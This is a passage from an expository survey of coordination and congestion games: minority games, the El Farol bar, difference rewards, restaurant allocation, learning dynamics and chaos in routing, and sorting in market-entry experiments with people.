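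A traffic model in *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents* gives a similar result. Each driver in a grid of 200 streets chooses between two routes, both 50 streets long. With more than about three drivers per street, traffic is evenly spread on average, but drivers who always take the apparently faster route keep switching, and the load on the streets fluctuates more than if they chose at random. These drivers overlook that the other route would have been a little busier if they had taken it. If drivers fully allow for this, each settles on one route and the fluctuations disappear.

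### When equilibrium is good for the group

In the minority game, reaching an equilibrium helps everyone because what benefits an agent also benefits the group. The minority game is a special case of a congestion game, in which the payoff from an option depends only on how many agents choose it. The economist Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that every congestion game has at least one equilibrium in which no agent chooses at random. His proof uses a single number for the whole group, now called the potential. Whenever an agent makes a selfish move, the potential falls by exactly the amount that agent gains. There are only finitely many combinations of choices, so such moves must eventually stop.

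In the minority game with linear payoffs, the potential is A²/2 plus a constant, so agents who lower the potential also lower the waste. In other congestion games, the outcome that minimizes the potential may not minimize the group's total cost.

Suppose ten drivers choose between a wide road that always takes 10 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for each car on it. The potential is the sum of the travel times the drivers would each face on joining if they joined each road one at a time.

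| Drivers on the narrow road | Minutes on the narrow road | Total minutes for all ten | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 75 | 65 |
| 8 | 8 | 84 | 56 |
| 9 | 9 | 91 | 55 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 55 |

The total travel time is lowest, at 75 minutes, with five drivers on each road. But a driver who moves from the wide road to the narrow one cuts their trip from 10 minutes to 6. This lowers the potential by 4 but raises the total by 1 minute, because the five drivers already on the narrow road each lose a minute. Drivers keep moving until nine or ten of them are on the narrow road. With ten there, the total is 100 minutes, so the price of anarchy is 100/75, or 1.33.

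The price of anarchy depends heavily on which equilibria one includes. In a minority game with 101 agents who are free to choose either side, every equilibrium without randomness has the lowest possible waste, so the price of anarchy is 1 if one counts only these. The coin-tossing equilibrium has an average waste 101 times the minimum. Because the equilibria differ so much, Marsili and Challet turn to how the agents learn.

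How much worse the same coin-tossing is than the best outcome also depends on the measure used. For travel time on Ezaki and colleagues' two identical roads, the difference is less than 1%.

### Paying agents for the difference they make

Drivers on the narrow road would not choose better if they calculated their own travel times more accurately, because those times leave out the delay they cause to others. One remedy is to change what the agents try to maximise. In the late 1990s, researchers at NASA developed a general method for this, which they called collective intelligence. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, reward each agent with

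D = G(everyone's choices) − G(the same choices without this agent),

where G is the group's total result. They named it the "wonderful life" utility, after the film in which a man sees what the world would have been like without him. It is now usually called a difference reward.

The second term does not depend on what the agent does, so any choice that raises the agent's reward raises the group's total by the same amount. On the narrow road with n cars, a driver's difference reward is −(2n − 1), which counts the driver's own n minutes plus one minute of delay for each of the n − 1 others. On the wide road it is −10. With these rewards, having five drivers on the narrow road is an equilibrium, since each of them gets −9 and a sixth would get −11. In the minority game, the difference reward is 1 plus twice the agent's ordinary payoff, so agents there already have suitable incentives if they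 allow for their own impact.

Rewarding every agent with the group total would also align their interests, but it makes learning difficult because an agent in a large group can hardly tell whether its own choice or everyone else's raised the total. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* describes the subtraction as removing the noise from other agents' choices while keeping the agent's own contribution.

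Wolpert and colleagues tested the method on a bar problem with 168 agents. Each week, every agent picks one of seven nights. A night with x visitors is worth x × e^(−x/6) to the group, and this value is highest with six visitors. Agents estimate the reward for each night from their own past visits and usually pick one with a high estimate, experimenting less over time. The table gives results from typical runs after 2,000 weeks.

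| Reward for each agent | Typical attendance | Group total |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share of its night's value | About 24 on every night | 3.25 |
| The group total | Uneven | 6.01 |
| Difference reward | Six on each of six nights, 132 on the seventh | 13.05 |

The formula gives a maximum of about 13.2, so the agents with difference rewards did almost as well as possible. Agents rewarded with the group total also reached the optimum, but they took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long. In a second version, where only one night had any value, they took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as agents with difference rewards, and did worse as the group grew. Difference rewards worked about equally well for all the group sizes tested, up to 420 agents.

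The best solution leaves 132 people in a badly overcrowded bar. If visitors shared each night's value equally, these people would leave, because anyone who moved to a night with six others would get about 0.31 instead of almost nothing. With difference rewards, that person would get about −0.03, because a seventh visitor lowers the night's total value, so staying put is slightly better. This is acceptable for software, whose designer can choose its goals. People would still care about their own evening, so a designer would have to back the rewards with real payments or charges. The group total also does not reflect how unequally the agents share it.

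Difference rewards also work outside the bar problem. Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari (2004), in *Improving search algorithms by using intelligent coordinates*, had 20 agents each place one item into a bin, with the goal of using as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, agents with difference rewards used an average of 3.5 bins, compared with 7.8 for agents rewarded with the group total.

Calculating what would have happened without an agent can be hard, but it is often easy in congestion problems because, as *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes, everything cancels out except the option the agent chose. An agent at the bar needs to know only how many people came on the night it chose and how the value of a night depends on attendance. If an agent cannot be left out of the calculation, the designer has to replace its action with a default, and *Difference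 Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) warns that choosing this default can be problematic. The designer can instead compare the result of the agent's action with the average result of the actions it might have taken.

Researchers now train teams of language models in a similar way. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) compares a team's result with the result when one model is removed, so that a model cannot free-ride on its partner. This often improved performance in tests with two models on mathematics problems, but the gains varied between models and datasets. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) argues that such comparisons can be exact when the written record contains everything that affects the agents' next steps, because one can change an entry and rerun the rest. However, these teams share a goal, so their success provides little evidence about agents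 competing for a limited resource.

### Is the designer of the rewards a controller?

Someone has to choose G and make sure that agents receive the right rewards. This may look like central control, but the usual reply is that nobody directs the agents' choices during play. In the seven-night experiment, the same formula applied to every agent and did not specify which night should be overcrowded or who should go then. The agents worked that out through their own learning.

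This reply depends on the rewards. A designer who rewarded agent 1 for coming on Monday and agent 2 for coming on Tuesday would in effect be assigning a rota. A reasonable test is whether the designer could write the reward rule without knowing which agent will end up doing what. Difference rewards pass this test. The agents work out the division of labour themselves, although the designer still decides what the group is trying to achieve.

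The methods also differ in how much central information they need during play. Rewarding each agent with the group total requires someone to collect the attendance for all seven nights and report the total to everyone. Difference rewards require only the attendance on the agent's own night. The score correction in the minority game needs no designer, since it only makes agents better at pursuing the payoffs they already have.

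### A bar that sets its own prices

*Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* makes the bar a player. Each week the bar sets a price, customers decide whether to come, and the bar adjusts the next price based on attendance and revenue. It tries to maximise long-term profit without becoming too full, too empty or bankrupt. Customers learn about other people's habits only on nights when they attend, so their observations may be biased towards quieter nights.

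The bar is more like a controller than a designer who fixes a reward formula in advance would be, because it changes the incentives during play and has interests of its own. It still does not tell anyone to come or stay away. According to the paper, flexible prices can reduce overcrowding, but a bar with market power may charge too much and keep attendance below the level that is best for everyone.

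That second effect requires customers who value the evening differently, but the paper's model treats them as alike. Suppose that a visit is worth 12 − K/10 dollars to each of 100 identical people when K of them attend, and that the bar has no costs. If entry is free, all 100 go, and each gets 2 dollars of enjoyment, for a total of 200. At a price of 6 dollars, attendance settles at 60, where a visit is worth what it costs. The total value is then 360 dollars, the highest possible. The price works much like a difference reward, because it nearly equals the 5.90 dollars of enjoyment that each visitor takes from the 59 others. But the bar keeps all 360 dollars, so the customers as a group are 200 dollars worse off than with free entry.

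This calculation assumes that attendance settles at each price, which is uncertain if the bar and its customers learn at the same time. A large discount could fill the bar, give everyone a bad evening and keep people away the following week, which would prompt another discount. The paper describes this cycle as one possibility and does not prove when prices and attendance would converge. It includes no simulations or data, so whether a bar that learns would reduce or increase the swings in attendance remains untested.

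## How quickly agents react to losing

Agents can coordinate badly even if each has a good reason to respond to a loss. If too many losers switch sides at once, they overcrowd the other side, and if too few switch, the imbalance lasts. The right number depends on how uneven the last round was. Coordination therefore depends on how quickly agents react, as well as on the ratio of histories to agents.

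### Winners stay, some losers switch

The effect of speed is easiest to see in a model without strategy tables, where winners stay on their side and each loser switches with probability p. If 61 of 101 agents are on the + side, the imbalance A is 21. The split becomes 51 to 50 if 10 or 11 of the 61 losers move, so p should be about 10.5/61, or 0.17. With p = 0.02, only about one agent would move per round, and the correction would take about nine rounds. The imbalance gets worse only if more than 21 losers move, about twice the right number, which corresponds to p above 21/61, or 0.34.

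A probability of 0.17 suits only this particular imbalance. At a split of 51 to 50, where nobody needs to move, it would send about nine agents across. Reents, Metzler and Kinzel (2000), in *A New Stochastic Strategy for the Minority Game*, calculated what happens in the long run if p never changes. They write p as 2x/N, so that about x losers switch per round when the split is nearly even. In large groups, the average of A² is then

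1 + 4x + (4/3) × x².

The number of agents does not appear in this formula. If one loser switches per round, A² averages about 6.3 whether the group has a thousand agents or a million, so volatility falls towards zero as the group grows. A different formula applies when p is so large that the majority changes sides every round:

volatility = (N × p² + 4 × (1 − p)) / (2 − p)².

The table gives values for 101 agents, using the first formula for the first three rows and the second for the other two.

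| Switching probability p | Losers who switch at a 51–50 split | Volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | about 1 | 0.06 |
| 0.10 | about 5 | 0.55 |
| 0.17 | about 9 | 1.3 |
| 0.50 | about 26 | 12 |
| 1 | all 51 | 101 |

With p = 0.5, about 67 agents are on one side, half of them leave, and the other side then has 67. This resembles the two-step herding cycle of the standard game, but it occurs without a history or strategy scores. Reents and colleagues point out that an agent could keep a separate choice for each history and reverse that choice with probability p whenever it lost. The average loss would be the same for any memory length, so alpha has no effect on how well these agents do.

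A small p keeps the waste low but makes the group slow to settle. After a round of coin-tossing, the number of agents who need to move is proportional to √N. With 10,001 agents it is about 40, so settling takes about 40 rounds if one agent moves at a time. To choose p, the agents also need to know roughly how many others there are. In this group, p = 0.02 would make about 100 losers switch per round, and volatility would be about 1.4, worse than coin-tossing.

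### Letting the imbalance set the rate

Both problems disappear if agents know how uneven the last round was. Dhar, Sasidevan and Chakrabarti (2011), in *Cooperation amongst competing agents in minority games*, assume that everyone learns the attendance on both sides. Δ is the number of agents the majority has beyond the smallest possible majority, which is 51 in a group of 101. Winners stay, and each loser switches with a probability that makes about Δ of them move. With 61 losers, Δ is 10 and each loser switches with probability 0.167.

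The number who move still varies by chance, typically by about √Δ, so each round reduces the excess to roughly its square root. If a million agents toss coins, the excess is typically about 400. It falls to about 20 after one round, then to 4 or 5, then to about 2. The number of rounds needed grows only as log log N, which hardly increases over any realistic range of group sizes.

Dhar and colleagues choose the exact value of p so that no agent can improve its chances in the next round by breaking the rule. Take a loser when Δ is 10. If it stays, it wins if at least 11 of the other losers switch. If it switches, it wins if at most nine of them do. If exactly ten switch, it loses either way, because its own choice creates the majority. Staying and switching each give it about a 44% chance of winning when an average of 10.16 losers switch. A winner has about a 56% chance of winning again if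 it stays and 32% if it switches.

Self-interest therefore only weakly supports reacting at roughly the speed the group needs. A loser does equally well by staying or switching while the others follow the rule, so it has no positive reason to switch with this particular probability p. Dhar and colleagues argue that it would do so because the common rule gives everyone the best long-run average payoff. This argument assumes that agents look beyond their own next payoff.

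The rule fails when the split is as even as possible, with 51 agents on one side and 50 on the other. Each loser would rather stay and let someone else leave, but if nobody leaves, the same 50 agents win forever. Dhar and colleagues show that no positive switching probabilities for the two sides would be acceptable to every agent. They therefore add a reset in which every agent, whether it won or lost, switches with a small probability when the split is this even.

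In one simulated setting, about 32 of 2,001 agents switch at each reset. Most of these moves cancel out, so attendance typically changes by only about six, and the group needs a few rounds to recover. Smaller resets waste less, but the same agents keep winning for longer. The current winners also have no selfish reason to take part, since they would win again if everyone stayed. Impatience also limits the gains, because volatility cannot fall much below 0.02 if 45 of the 2,001 agents toss coins as soon as the split is perfect.

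### As many restaurants as customers

The same question arises when agents have many options. In the Kolkata Paise Restaurant problem, N customers each choose one of N restaurants every day, and each restaurant can serve only one person. If several customers choose the same one, one eats and the others go without lunch. In some versions, customers also agree on a ranking of the restaurants.

If everyone chooses at random, the probability that a given customer does not choose a given restaurant is 1 − 1/N, and the probability that none of the N customers choose it is (1 − 1/N)^N. For large N this is about 1/e, or 37%. About 63% of the restaurants therefore serve a meal, and about 63% of the customers eat.

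Learning from the previous day can make this worse, as *The Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem and Resource Utilization* (2007) already reported for some simple rules. *Econophysics Through Computation* (2020) simulates customers who choose at random among the restaurants that were empty the day before. Only about 46% of the restaurants are then in use, because everyone crowds into yesterday's empty places and abandons the rest. The figure follows from a short calculation. If a share f of the restaurants was in use, N customers spread over the other (1 − f) × N, so a steady state requires

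f = (1 − f) × (1 − e^(−1/(1 − f))),

which gives f = 0.457.

Customers do much better if only the surplus at each restaurant moves. In *Statistics of the Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem* (2010), a customer who was one of n people at a restaurant returns with probability 1/n and otherwise picks another restaurant at random. On average, one of the n returns and the rest leave. About 80% of restaurants are in use under this rule.

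An approximate calculation explains the 80%. If no restaurant ever gets more than two customers, the share that gets two, a, must equal the share that gets none, since there are as many customers as restaurants. On average, one customer leaves each crowded restaurant, and these customers fill a × a of all restaurants that were empty. Both customers leave a crowded restaurant with probability 1/4, and the probability that nobody replaces them is about 1 − a, so a × (1 − a)/4 of all restaurants become empty. The two flows balance when a is 1/5, which leaves 80% of restaurants with customers.

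This rule works within about ten days even when N is large, according to *Achieving Maximum Utilization in Optimal Time for Learning or Convergence* (2023). A variant fills every restaurant but takes about e × N days, or 272 days for 100 customers. The paper suggests that customers without a central controller cannot reach full use in finite time as N goes to infinity, and it recommends the 80% rule as the best compromise.

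That pessimism seems to depend on how little the customers can see. Dhar and colleagues describe a rule that fills every restaurant in a time proportional to log N. Customers who ate go to the restaurant ranked one place higher the next day, or to the bottom one if they were at the top. Those who did not eat pick one of yesterday's empty restaurants at random and go to the one ranked just above it, with the same wraparound. The customers who ate never collide because they all shift together, and the number of hungry customers always equals the number of free restaurants. About 63% of the hungry therefore find a place each day. Out of 100 customers, about 37, then 14, 5 and 2 miss lunch on successive days.

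The time still grows without limit, so the 2023 paper's statement is still strictly true. But a million customers would need about 14 days instead of 2.7 million. They would have to know which restaurants were empty the day before, while under the 80% rule they need only the number of people who came to their own. Once everyone eats, the customers also rotate through all the restaurants, so nobody is stuck with a bad one.

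### Noise in the choice of strategy

In the standard minority game, a one-point lead is enough to make an agent switch strategies. This can be so harmful that agents who use their worst-scoring strategy can do better on average than those who use their best, as *Strategy switches and co-action equilibria in a minority game* (2012) notes.

In *A thermal model for adaptive competition in a market*, Cavagna, Garrahan and colleagues (1999) made agents react less sharply to losing by adding chance to their choice of strategy. In their thermal minority game, an agent uses a strategy with a probability proportional to e^(U/T), where U is the strategy's score and T is the temperature. At T = 0 the agent always uses its highest-scoring strategy, and at very high temperatures it chooses almost at random. If one of two strategies leads by a point, the agent uses it 73% of the time at T = 1 and about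 52% of the time at T = 10.

Cavagna and colleagues simulated 100 agents at a ratio equivalent to an alpha of 0.1, where standard agents herd. The group did better than random play across a more than hundredfold range of temperatures. Noise did not help above the critical ratio, where there is no herding to prevent.

In these simulations, volatility returned to the random level at high temperatures. Challet, Marsili and Zecchina objected in *Comment on "Thermal Model for Adaptive Competition in a Market"* that the runs had been too short, and Cavagna and colleagues accepted this in their *Reply*. Scores accumulate, so the gap between two strategies eventually outweighs any fixed temperature. Until then, agents behave almost randomly, as Garrahan, Moro and Sherrington (2000) also explain in *Continuous time dynamics of the Thermal Minority Game*. Settling takes about N × T rounds. For 100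 agents at a temperature of 100, that is 10,000 rounds, which is all the original simulations allowed for settling.

The two groups also disagreed about whether temperature matters at all once the agents have settled. *Continuum time limit and stationary states of the Minority Game* largely resolves this by showing that 1/T acts as a learning rate. As mentioned earlier, the speed of learning does not affect long-run volatility above the critical alpha, but below it faster learning increases volatility. The change becomes large at a learning rate of about

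4 / ((1 + √alpha)² × (1 − Q)),

where Q is the average of the agents' squared leanings. It is 0 if they all use both strategies equally and 1 if they are all frozen. A group with more committed agents can therefore learn faster before it starts to swing. For an alpha of 0.1 and equal starting scores, the formula gives a critical rate of about 2.6, in units where a strategy's score changes by |A|/2^m per round. Very slow learners in the same group would have a volatility of about 0.44. The formula neglects some of the randomness in the game, but it predicted the onset of large swings reasonably well in simulations of 160 to 640 agents.

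### Agents that learn a value for each action

In Q-learning, agents have no ready-made strategies. An agent keeps a number, Q, for each action in each situation, and this number estimates the total future reward from taking that action. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal coordination of resources*, applied the method to a bar with 101 potential visitors and room for half of them. The situation is last week's attendance, and being in the minority earns one point. After each round, the agent updates the Q of the action it took:

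new Q = 0.9 × old Q + 0.1 × (reward + 0.9 × expected value of the next situation).

The 0.1 is the learning rate, which is the weight given to the latest experience. The 0.9 inside the brackets is the discount factor, which is the weight given to future rewards. Agents use the same temperature formula as in the thermal game to choose whether to go or stay, with Q in place of the score. The table converts the results to the definition of volatility in which random play gives 1.

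| Temperature | Typical behaviour | Volatility |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | Attendance repeats in a cycle, often an uneven one | About 1 |
| Up to 0.012 | Poor cycles become rarer | Falling |
| 0.012 to 0.24 | Attendance is always 50 or 51 | 0.01, the minimum |
| Above 0.24 | Coordination breaks down | Rises above 1, then falls back |
| Above about 5 | Agents choose almost at random | About 1 |

At very low temperatures, agents stick to whichever action has a slight advantage, and the group can get stuck in a repeating cycle. In one run, attendance repeated every six rounds. A cycle is stable if every agent wins at least once during it. An agent that never wins gradually loses its preferences, starts to choose unpredictably and breaks the cycle. Even at a temperature near zero, about 30% of runs ended in an almost even split. Raising the temperature adds occasional random choices, which disrupt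 the poor cycles but not the even split, so this share rises to 100% at a temperature of 0.012. The group reaches the even split fastest at about 0.034.

Above 0.24, random choices are frequent enough to spread. By changing which side wins, they weaken other agents' preferences and lead to more random choices. Zheng and colleagues attribute the worse-than-random results to a mixture of fast and slow agents. Some keep a strong preference for a long time and hold attendance away from the middle, while the others fluctuate around that shifted level. This mechanism differs from herding.

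Learning speed matters as well as noise. At a temperature of 0.1, agents with a low learning rate and a high discount factor reached the even split, while those with a high learning rate and a low discount factor did worse than coin-tossing.

High temperatures permanently ruin coordination among these agents, whereas in the thermal game they mainly delay it. The difference probably comes from how the two kinds of agent remember. Scores in the thermal game can grow without limit, but Q cannot exceed 10 for these agents because they earn at most one point per round and the discount factor is 0.9. A high enough temperature therefore always makes their choices nearly random.

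*Dual Reinforcement Learning Synergy in Resource Allocation* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gave Q-learners less information. Its 301 agents saw only the last three winning sides, and Q-learners acted at random 1% of the time. The learning rate and discount factor were again 0.1 and 0.9. A population of Q-learners alone did better than random play. Replacing some of them with standard agents, which had two strategies each, reduced volatility further, but volatility jumped once the number of standard agents passed a threshold. A population of only standard agents would herd here because alpha is only 0.027.

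Below the threshold, the fluctuations of the two kinds of agent partly cancelled, and volatility was lower for the whole population than for either part. Some Q-learners had learned to follow the recent trend, which traders call a momentum strategy. This stopped either side from being underused for long, but these agents earned less.

Q-learning does not guarantee good coordination. According to *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, some earlier Q-learning groups avoided herding but still fluctuated widely. The review attributes this to agents considering only their own actions. That is plausible, since Zheng's agents saw the exact attendance and reached the best possible split. But the studies also differ in how agents explore, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of information. The nearly random agents mentioned earlier also keep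 volatility low, but they adjust their choice probabilities directly from past payoffs, without estimating future rewards.

### When fast learning becomes chaotic

On roads, fast learning can prevent traffic from ever settling. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, study a large population of drivers who choose between two roads, where the cost of each road is proportional to its traffic. The drivers use a common learning method called multiplicative weights. Every day they reduce the probability of taking each road by a factor that depends on its cost, then rescale the two probabilities so that they add up to 1. If a share x of drivers takes the first road today, tomorrow's share is

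x / (x + (1 − x) × e^(a × (x − b))).

Here b is the share in equilibrium, and a is essentially the total traffic multiplied by the learning rate.

Suppose the roads are identical, so b is 0.5, and 60% of drivers start on the first road. With a = 4, the share is 50.1% the next day. With a = 10, the share goes to 36%, 70% and 24% on the next three days, and eventually alternates between about 14.5% and 85.5%. The average cost is then about 50% higher than with an even split. The swings persist whenever a is above 8, twice the value that corrects a small imbalance in one step. The same factor of two appeared in the group of 101 agents.

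For very large a, almost all drivers take the same road and change roads together every day, so the cost approaches twice the minimum. The game's only equilibrium is optimal, so the price of anarchy is 1, but that ratio doesn't measure the cost for drivers who never reach the equilibrium.

If the roads differ, the equilibrium becomes unstable when a exceeds 2/(b × (1 − b)), or about 9.5 for a 70–30 split. With enough traffic, the daily shares become chaotic. Some sequences that start from different shares repeatedly come very close together and then separate, so a small error in measuring today's traffic can make a long-range forecast wrong. The long-run average share on each road still equals the equilibrium share exactly, so the swings don't show up in the average, which can also happen in Arthur's bar.

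*Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2021) extends these results to a broad family of learning methods. It also shows that some games have both a stable equilibrium and chaos, and the starting point determines which one the drivers reach. Traffic's recovery from a small disturbance therefore does not rule out chaos.

These theorems are about idealised drivers, so their practical importance depends on how strongly real drivers react. Bielawski and colleagues cite experiments in which people learn much faster than the usual performance guarantees for such methods allow. Drivers probably also react more strongly when delays are longer, and in the model this stronger reaction makes heavy traffic unstable.

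### What agents need to know

Each of these rules needs some feedback during play, and most also depend on something that agents or their designer must choose beforehand.

| Rule | Feedback each agent needs | Choices made beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed switching probability | Whether it won | A probability suited to the number of agents |
| Switching set by the imbalance | The size of the majority | The size of resets |
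| Returning with probability 1/n | The number of customers at its own restaurant | None |
| Rotation through restaurants | Whether it ate, and which restaurants were empty | A common ranking |
| Q-learning at the bar | Last week's attendance and whether it won | Temperature, learning rate and discount factor |
| Multiplicative weights | The cost of both roads | A learning rate suited to total traffic |

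These rules, like difference rewards, don't assign a choice to any particular agent. Publishing the size of A gives agents more information than the standard game does, but it isn't central control. Agents may not need anyone to publish it, because a diner in the crowded restaurant who knows there are 101 diners in total can work out the imbalance by counting the 61 people there.

The settings in the last column are a better candidate for hidden central help. In most of these simulations, a researcher chose the switching probability or temperature for the whole group and could see which values worked. How much this matters depends on how precise the choice has to be. Zheng's Q-learners reached the best split over a 20-fold range of temperatures, and the range hardly changed between 101 and 1,001 agents. Dhar's agents can calculate their switching probability from their own interests, but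 they still need to agree on how large the resets should be. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on how the agents weigh fairness against efficiency, which their model does not determine.

On the two roads, the learning rate has to fall as traffic grows. One driver who learned more slowly would hardly affect the swings, so most drivers would have to lower their learning rates together. If they all used the same navigation software, its developer could do this by changing one setting, without telling any driver which road to take.

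## Settling into fixed roles

The rules so far reduce fluctuations by controlling how often agents change their minds, but agents can also stop changing their minds altogether. In the bar game with ten people and room for six, suppose six people always go and the other four never do. Attendance is then six every week. If each of the ten went with probability 0.6, attendance would also average six, but its standard deviation would be about 1.5 and the bar would be too full in 38% of weeks. Economists call a lasting division into goers and stayers "sorting".

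Fixed roles divide the payoffs unequally. With the payoffs used earlier (10 for an uncrowded bar, −2 for a crowded one and 1 for staying at home), the group earns the maximum of 64 points, but each of the six regulars gets 10 and each of the four who stay at home gets 1. If all ten had instead attended with the same probability, set at its best value, each could have expected about 4.2. The division is an equilibrium, so those who stay at home can't gain by turning up. But they are no worse off than in the equilibrium in which identical agents randomize.

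### Why habits diverge

Nobody has to assign these roles. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, an agent keeps a running total for each action and adds the payoff whenever it takes that action. It then chooses each action with a probability equal to that action's share of the two totals. Duffy and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*, work out where this leads when N people repeatedly decide whether to enter a market. Staying out pays a fixed amount v. Entering pays v + r × (c − m), where m is the number of entrants, c is the market's capacity and r sets how much each extra entrant costs the others. If an agent enters with probability y, the expected change in y after one round is approximately

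y × (1 − y) × r × (c − 1 − expected number of other entrants) / Q,

where Q is the sum of the agent's two totals. Since Q keeps growing, learning slows down.

The bracket is zero for everyone in the equilibrium where all agents randomize alike. If one agent happens to enter a little more often, the others face more competition and enter less, which makes entry more attractive for the first agent and widens the difference between them. If all the agents enter too often, they all cut back. The group's average entry rate therefore moves back toward equilibrium while individual rates move away from it. Duffy and Hopkins prove that, for almost any capacity that is not a whole number, reinforcement learners end up with some always entering and the rest always staying out.

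The formula also implies that, with six agents near the randomizing equilibrium, an error they all share shrinks five times as fast as differences between them grow. A group can thus get its average right long before any agent has a settled role, and a short experiment could easily detect only the first change.

Payoffs at El Farol drop abruptly rather than smoothly, because one person too many makes the evening unpleasant for everyone there. Whitehead (2008), in *Three Essays on Bounded Rationality and Individual Learning in Repeated Games*, proves that reinforcement learners sort in this case too. His explanation is that people who rarely go are usually disappointed when they do, while regulars usually have a good time. In the example with ten people, each regular shares the bar with five other regulars, but an outsider who drops in meets six. The outsider's own arrival makes the bar too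 crowded, so the outsider concludes that it is always crowded.

Another chapter of Whitehead's thesis studies large populations whose members meet in random pairs. It suggests that, under certain conditions, each individual settles on one action, while the population as a whole shows the same proportions of actions as if everyone were randomizing. Average behaviour therefore cannot show whether individuals have settled into fixed roles.

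### Entry games that looked like magic

The best-known human evidence comes from an experiment that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman ran in the 1980s, in which people decided at the same time whether to enter a market. He announced a number, N*, and entry paid less the more people entered. Within a few rounds the number of entrants was within one or two of N*, although no participant had a consistent strategy that made sense. Kahneman later wrote that the results "struck me as magical" (quoted in Bejarano and Shortle, 2011, *Coordination and Miss-Coordination in Market Entry Games*). He eventually realized that he had been watching an equilibrium.

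Random play with a suitable probability would look much the same. If 20 people toss coins to decide whether to enter a market with room for ten, the number of entrants will be within two of the capacity in 74% of rounds. Sundali, Rapoport and Seale (1995), in *Coordination in Market Entry Games with Symmetric Players*, used groups of 20 and told them the capacity before each round. They report that the group as a whole coordinated quickly, while individuals differed considerably in how they decided. Rapoport, Seale, Erev and Sundali (1998), in *Equilibrium Play in Large Group Market Entry Games*, found the same combination, and also that the individual differences did not shrink with practice. These results show that the groups matched the equilibrium average, but not that they fluctuated less than independent choosers would.

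Erev and Rapoport (1998), in *Coordination, "Magic," and Reinforcement Learning in a Market Entry Game*, offered reinforcement learning as the explanation. Their groups of 12 quickly approached the equilibrium average, as a simple reinforcement model predicts. Duffy and Hopkins note that people in this experiment also switched between entering and staying out less often as it went on. This would be expected if sorting had begun, but the sessions lasted only 20 rounds, probably too few for it to finish.

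Sorting into fixed roles was also hard in earlier experiments, because many of them changed the capacity from round to round. Someone who always enters a market with room for 15 may need to stay out when there is room for only three. Players can still divide up entry by adopting different cutoffs. If 20 players have cutoffs of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and each enters only when the capacity is at least their cutoff, exactly the right number will enter at every capacity. In *An experimental study of coordination and learning in iterated two-market entry games*, Rapoport, Seale and Winter report that most players settled on cutoffs with experience. This division is efficient but unequal, since the player with the lowest cutoff enters every time and the one with the highest almost never does.

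### A hundred rounds of the same game

Duffy and Hopkins designed an experiment to give sorting a fair chance. Nine groups of six students each played 100 rounds with a constant capacity of 2.1. Staying out paid $8. Entering paid $10.20 for a lone entrant, $8.20 each for two and $6.20 each for three. Students were paid for four rounds drawn at random. In the equilibria without randomness, two people enter and four stay out.

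Players in three of the nine groups saw only their own payoffs and didn't know they were playing against other people. Players in another three groups knew the payoff rule and learned after each round how many had entered. Those in the last three also saw what each player, identified by number, had chosen.

The table covers the last 50 rounds. The final two columns are benchmarks calculated from the entry rates that Duffy and Hopkins report. Both assume that the six people entered independently, but one uses the same probability for everyone and the other uses each person's actual rate.

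| Feedback | Average entrants | Standard deviation | Benchmark: same rate for all | Benchmark: own rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 1.54 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| Own payoff | 1.86 | 0.80 | 1.13 | 0.79 |
| Own payoff | 2.08 | 0.60 | 1.17 | 0.70 |
| Number of entrants | 2.04 | 0.87 | 1.16 | 0.99 |
| Number of entrants | 2.32 | 0.55 | 1.19 | 0.75 |
| Number of entrants | 2.40 | 0.83 | 1.20 | 0.93 |
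| Everyone's choices | 2.00 | 0.20 | 1.15 | 0.20 |
| Everyone's choices | 2.06 | 0.68 | 1.16 | 0.74 |
| Everyone's choices | 2.22 | 0.67 | 1.18 | 0.78 |

Eight of the nine groups fluctuated less than six identical random players would have, and one group matched them. Most of the reduction came from lasting differences between people, since the benchmark that includes only those differences is close to the observed fluctuation. The clearest exception is the group with a standard deviation of 0.55. One of its members entered 74% of the time over the last 50 rounds but 20% over the last ten, while another went from 44% to 100%. The second player seems to have taken the first player's place in the market.

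The only groups that sorted completely were those that saw everyone's choices. One reached a permanent division in round 54 and another in round 85, while the third maintained a division for only seven rounds. Of the groups with less feedback, those whose members saw only their own payoffs came closer to sorting by the end than those who knew the payoff rule and the number of entrants. Duffy and Hopkins measure sorting with the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, applied to each person's share of all entries. It would be 0 if everyone entered equally often and 0.667 if two people made all the entries. In the last ten rounds it averaged 0.62 for groups that saw only their own payoffs, 0.50 for those that knew the number of entrants, and 0.65 for those that saw everyone's choices.

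The learning models don't predict that it matters who entered, since an entrant's payoff depends only on how many others there are. It may matter because visible players can claim a place. In the group that sorted first, three people competed for two places, and their average payoff dropped to $6.20 over ten rounds before one of them gave up. But Duffy and Hopkins found no other clear case of this, and they think learning explains the results as a whole better than deliberate reputation-building.

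Less fluctuation did not raise these groups' earnings above those from random play. Over all 100 rounds, average payoffs in the nine groups ranged from $7.47 to $7.85, below the $8 that everyone could have earned by never entering and that the randomizing equilibrium also pays. Too many people had entered early on, and the fully sorted groups recovered their losses slowly because they then earned only about $8.07 per person. The group that fluctuated as much as random players earned the most in the last ten rounds, $8.13, because it averaged only 1.1 entrants.

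### Roads and minority games with people

In a route-choice experiment published in 2007, Reinhard Selten and colleagues had groups of 18 people choose between a main road and a side road 200 times. In equilibrium, 12 people take the main road and 6 take the side road. The average numbers were very close to this split, but the traffic kept fluctuating until the end. It fluctuated slightly less when people learned the travel times on both roads than when they learned only their own.

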